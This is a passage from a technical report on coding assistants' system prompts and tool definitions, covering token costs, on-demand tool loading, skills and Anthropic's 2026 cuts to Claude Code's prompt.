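The differences in tasks solved are small enough to be due to chance. Token use differed much more, but not in line with the length of the starting prompt. The minimal assistant pi used more input tokens than Codex with both models, and nearly twice as many with GLM. With GLM, renting the hardware for all 64 tasks cost about $23 for Codex and $45 for each of the others, because Codex finished in half the time.

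How an assistant works through a task can therefore affect total token use more than what it sends at the start. Systima also found that Claude Code used fewer tokens in total than OpenCode on a task with several steps, because it combined tool calls into fewer requests.

imec's comparison has limits of its own. The institute left out runs in which pi got stuck repeating itself until a four-hour limit ended them, so the table flatters pi. None of the assistants ran with the models its developers mainly design it for, and Claude Code might gain more from its long instructions with a Claude model.

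Benchmarks that count solved bugs also don't measure much of what the extra text is meant to do. Claude Code's description of its terminal tool had 10,637 characters in May 2026, OpenCode's had 9,936 and pi's had 248. *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* attributes most of the difference to rules that protect the user's work, such as bans on overwriting shared code and on committing files that may contain passwords. An assistant could break all of these rules and still fix every bug in the test. Neither Ben Sghaier and colleagues nor imec measured whether the longer descriptions prevent such damage.

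## Late 2025 to 2026: shorter instructions and tools loaded on demand

In August 2025, one popular add-on could take up more than twice as much of the context window as a coding assistant's own system prompt. Over the following year, Anthropic and OpenAI let models load tool definitions on demand. Anthropic also cut much of the system prompt that Claude Code sends to its newest models.

### The pressure from added tools

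The programmer Geoffrey Huntley estimated that the system prompts of the coding assistants Amp and Cursor used about 24,000 of the 200,000 tokens in Claude 4's context window. The MCP server for GitHub added 93 tools and another 55,000 tokens, or 31% of the remaining space. Willison, who cited the estimate in *too many model context protocol servers and LLM allocations on the dance floor* (2025), recommended command-line programs instead. Any leading model that can run terminal commands can use GitHub's own program, `gh`, without instructions, so it takes up almost no tokens. The model can learn to use an unfamiliar program by reading its help text.

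In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gave the cost of a typical set of five MCP servers:

| MCP server | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

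At Anthropic, one set of tool definitions had reached 134,000 tokens, two thirds of a 200,000-token context window. With large collections of tools, models also chose the wrong tool or filled in the wrong arguments, especially when tools had similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

### How a model loads a tool on demand

Suppose that the ferry company's chatbot now has 60 tools, for timetables, bookings, refunds and so on. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a guide for developers, describes a procedure that would handle the raincoat question like this:

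1. The harness sends all 60 definitions, plus a search tool. It marks the definitions that the model doesn't need at the start with `defer_loading: true`.
2. Anthropic's server leaves the marked definitions out of the text it gives the model. The model sees only the search tool and the unmarked tools.
3. The model searches for "weather". The server compares this with the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments.
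4. The server finds up to five matching tools and inserts their full definitions into the conversation.
5. The model calls `get_forecast`. The definition stays in the conversation, so the model can use the tool again without another search.

The server adds the new definitions after the existing text, so the start of the request doesn't change and prompt caching still works. But the harness sends all 60 definitions with each request, so someone who recorded the ferry company's traffic would count text that never reaches the model.

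Claude Code instead gives the model the names of the withheld tools, and the model uses a tool called `ToolSearch` to get a definition. *Deferred Tool Loading in Claude Code* gives the example of a user asking for the program's release notes. The model sees the name `WebSearch`, requests that tool's definition and then searches the web.

In Anthropic's example of a large tool collection, the tool definitions and the rest of the starting text take up about 77,000 tokens. Loading tools on demand cuts this by 89%, to about 8,700 tokens, including 500 for the search tool and 3,000 for the three to five tools that the model finds.

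Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points because it made fewer mistakes to begin with. The proportional drop in errors was similar, at about half for Opus 4 and two fifths for Opus 4.5.

OpenAI introduced its own tool search with GPT-5.4, which The Next Web (2026) covered on 5 March. OpenAI tested it on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, and VentureBeat reports that it reduced total token use by 47% without lowering accuracy. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 89% because OpenAI counted all tokens used during the tasks, including tool call results, while Anthropic's example covers only the text before the work begins.

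When a developer defers tools individually with OpenAI's method, the model still receives each tool's name and description, so the saving is mostly the argument schemas. That would save little in Claude Code, Qwen Code and OpenCode, where descriptions make up most of the tool text. To save more, OpenAI recommends putting tools into groups, ideally of fewer than ten. The model then receives only one name and description for the whole group until it searches.

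Coding assistants did not all adopt the method at once. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI's Codex still loaded most MCP tool definitions at the start, according to *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026).

### Skills

Skills apply the same idea to instructions. Each skill is usually a text file with a name and a short description. The harness lists the names and descriptions at the start, and the model opens the full text when a task needs it. A long skill can be split into several files, so the model may need to open only one of them.

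Claude Code has supported skills since version 2.0.20, released on 17 October 2025, according to a copy of its changelog on the site Claude Fast. Other companies soon added support for them too. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses and found that nine supported skills and eight supported MCP.

Anthropic shortened its own system prompt by moving detailed directions for reviewing and verifying code into separate skills, because Claude needed those directions only for some tasks.

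The list of skills still takes up space in every session. In the latest recorded release of Claude Code, the lists of skills, subagents and tools contain roughly 6,000 characters. A user who installs many skills will have a longer list.

### What on-demand loading costs

Each search adds a round trip, in which the harness sends the conversation again and the user waits. Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* therefore advises loading every tool at the start if there are fewer than about ten and their definitions fit comfortably in the context window. Tool search would only slow down the original ferry chatbot, which had a single forecast tool. For larger collections, Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded.

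The model may also fail to find the right tool or never look for it. If a search has no matches, the model gets an empty list rather than an error message, and it could conclude that no such tool exists. OpenAI likewise warns that its version "depends on finding the relevant tool". Anthropic once had to fix the ranking in Claude Code's search because a user could paste the exact name of an MCP tool and the search would not bring it up.

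No published figures separate these failures from other mistakes. The accuracy gains in Anthropic's tests suggest that, with a large collection of tools, these failures reduce accuracy less than the confusion of having every tool loaded. This may not hold for a small collection.

On-demand loading also weakens some rules in tool descriptions. A limit such as "Use it only for today or tomorrow" still works, because the model loads the description before it calls the tool. But an instruction to prefer a tool over a terminal command has no effect if the model never loads the description. Developers can compensate by naming the available kinds of tool in the system prompt, as Anthropic recommends, which moves a little tool text back into the prompt.

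### The release that hid 18 tools for a day

Claude Code version 2.1.69, from March 2026, seemed to be a large-scale test of on-demand loading. Paixão and colleagues found that it replaced 18 tool definitions with `ToolSearch`, which cut the first request by 74%, from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day later.

Anthropic's long changelog for Claude Code 2.1.69 doesn't mention the new behaviour. The definitions probably came back because of the gateway fix in 2.1.70, which would also have affected the researchers' redirected connection. Most gateways don't pass on the markers that identify which definitions the provider should insert, and users behind them were getting errors, so Claude Code stopped using the markers on gateway connections.

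Other evidence suggests that Anthropic kept on-demand loading for everyone else. The *Changelog* for version 2.1.76 includes a fix for a bug specific to tools loaded through `ToolSearch`, which lost their argument schemas when Claude Code summarised a long conversation to save space. On 30 April, a user reported in *Claude Code defers most of its tool surface behind a search* (2026) that Claude Code still withheld most definitions and loaded only a few core tools, including Read, Edit and Bash.

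Anthropic may still have reversed part of the change. Version 2.1.69 seems to have withheld even Bash. Tool definitions normally make up about 80% of Claude Code's request, which would be some 62,000 characters here, and 57,221 characters disappeared. That leaves about 5,000, while Bash's description alone has about 10,000. The description also contains the instruction to name Claude as co-author, which is missing from only one of the 493 recorded releases, most likely 2.1.69. If Bash was withheld, Anthropic tried loading even the core tools on demand and then decided to load them at the start. Tool search also needed fixes. In 2.1.69, the model sometimes returned an empty reply right after using `ToolSearch`, because the format of the inserted definitions could make it stop early.

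### Cutting the system prompt by 80%

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Earlier cuts were much smaller. Version 2.0 removed 19 lines in September 2025, and a release the following month saved 1,400 tokens.

The shorter prompt was in use before the announcement. According to Anthropic's list of changes for version 2.1.154, from 28 May, a "lean system prompt" had become the default for all models except Haiku, Sonnet, and Opus 4.7 and earlier.

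The rule on comments is an example of what Anthropic changed. The old prompt told Claude to "default to writing no comments" and never to write more than one short line. It also banned planning documents unless the user asked for them. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that resembles the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". The recorded requests contain the new wording from version 2.1.154 onward, so the lean prompt of May and the new prompt of July are almost certainly the same or very similar.

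Anthropic had known that the old rule was sometimes wrong, because very complex code can need long comments and users have their own preferences. It kept the rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The rule also conflicted with other instructions. Anthropic found requests in its employees' session records that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but the conflict made this take more reasoning.

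Anthropic also changed its advice on examples. In November 2025 it recommended adding sample calls to tool definitions, which had raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in its tests of tool calls with complicated arguments. By July 2026 it had found that examples of tool use make its newest models explore fewer possibilities. It now prefers self-explanatory arguments, such as a to-do list tool's status argument, which can only be "pending", "in_progress" or "completed". Both findings may be right, because the earlier tests concerned details a model can't easily guess, such as date formats and customer numbers.

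### Where the instructions went

The recordings by Paixão and colleagues allow a comparison between Claude Code's request just before version 2.1.69 and the one from August. The March figures for the parts of the request are limits, calculated from the text that disappeared in 2.1.69.

| Characters | March 2026 (2.1.68) | August 2026 (2.1.243) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 77,601 | 74,078 |
| Tool definitions | at least 57,221 | 57,346 |
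| Tool definitions without the Workflow description | at least 57,221 | 38,056 |
| Everything else | at most 20,380 | 16,732 |

These figures don't match a cut of over 80%. The system prompt had at most 20,380 characters in March and 9,517 in August, so it shrank by at most 53%. All the text outside the tool definitions shrank by at most 18%. Anthropic may have left some parts out of its count, such as memory instructions, or the prompt may have grown before or after the cut.

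Anthropic mainly attributes the shorter prompt to newer models' better judgement. The strongest evidence for this is that older models kept the long prompt, since Anthropic could have removed useless text for every model. The type of text removed also fits this explanation, as instructions on analysing, changing and checking code make up 12% of the instruction text in the median release but only 1% in the latest. Among the four open-source assistants, about a third of the changes with a stated reason were meant to correct or steer the model's behaviour, and a model that behaves well needs fewer such corrections.

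Anthropic also shortened the instructions by removing duplicates. It sometimes had to repeat an instruction for earlier models, so it had explained tools in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions. It now explains them only in the descriptions, which made advice about tools a much smaller part of the instruction text.

Anthropic may have moved some rules from the system prompt into tool descriptions, but the descriptions didn't become longer overall. The Workflow tool seems to have arrived with version 2.1.154, which introduced the feature it controls. Excluding its 19,290-character description, the tool definitions were a third shorter in August than in March, although the number of tools was about the same. Anthropic therefore seems to have shortened the older definitions too, but the Workflow description offset the reduction.

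Some instructions have moved to places such as skills and later messages, so a count of the first request misses them. Since version 2.1.154, Claude Code has also inserted system messages mid-conversation, which Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to accept. This gives Anthropic another reason to send newer models a shorter starting prompt.

Anthropic didn't mention the new messages in its list of changes. According to *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), Claude Code added one about every three turns, and an update to LiteLLM's gateway moved each one into the main system prompt. This made most of the cached text unusable, and some customers' daily costs doubled or tripled.

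Barbaste and colleagues compared the code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and concluded that rules of behaviour were also moving from prompt text into the harness's settings. For example, a setting can make the harness block a command that would delete files outside a project, instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction in the prompt. But their copy of Claude Code was a snapshot that circulated after the source code leaked, so it may predate the lean prompt.

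The recorded requests only partly support this trend. Text about permissions and risky operations did not shrink in any of the five assistants between the first and latest releases, and in Qwen Code it grew by 3,400 characters. Developers may be adding settings without deleting the corresponding instructions. The four open-source assistants also did not make a cut like Anthropic's. Directives still made up 84% to 87% of their instruction text in August, while Claude Code's share had fallen to 54%.

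### Why shorter instructions raise the tool share

If T is the length of the tool definitions and S the length of the system prompt, the tools' share of the two is:

T / (T + S)

Shortening the system prompt raises the share taken up by tool definitions, even if the tools stay the same. In de Ridder's measurement, Claude Code had 62,600 characters of tool definitions and a 15,600-character system prompt, so tool definitions made up 80% of the total. Cutting the system prompt by 80% would leave 3,120 characters and raise the share to 95%. Moving 5,000 characters from the system prompt into tool descriptions would raise it to 86% without shortening the request.

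Loading tools on demand reduces T, which lowers the share. A high share can mean that an assistant has many tools or that its developers wrote few other instructions, and readers need the absolute lengths to tell which.

### What coding evaluations leave untested

Anthropic's finding of "no measurable loss" applies to coding evaluations, which usually check whether the finished program works. Scores on such tests may not depend much on the system prompt. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which software automatically improved a harness and researchers then tested the changes separately. New tools, long-term memory and code around the model accounted for the improvement, while changes to the system prompt alone did not help. The reported results of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal assistant with about 100 lines of code and a single tool, are in the same range on real software bugs as those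 of far larger harnesses, though the models and dates differ.

A test of this kind might not detect that Claude wrote comments a team dislikes, created unwanted documents or explained its work badly. It is even less likely to reveal rare accidents, and Anthropic wrote some of the old rules to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. If an accident never happens in n independent test runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at a 95% confidence level. For 500 runs, that is 0.6%, or 6,000 accidents in a million sessions. Anthropic has not published the number of runs or a separate test of such accidents.

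### OpenAI's retired style rules

OpenAI gave a similar reason for shortening a different kind of document, its Model Spec. In the October 2026 revision, it removed much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It kept firm limits on what its models may do.

Saving tokens can't have been the motive, because OpenAI uses the Model Spec to guide training and doesn't send it with each request. Developers' prompts won't get shorter as a result. The behavior that the old rules described may also remain in the models, since training can preserve a text's effect after the text is removed, as context distillation did in 2021.

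Models with better judgement still need some kinds of instruction. Anthropic's chat prompt for Opus 5, one of the models that got the shorter Claude Code prompt, grew by 28% between July and November 2026, mostly through rules on politics and children's medicine. Although a capable model can tell from the surrounding code how many comments to write, it can't work out from a conversation that Anthropic allows it to name a candidate, but not a party, that fits a voter's priorities.
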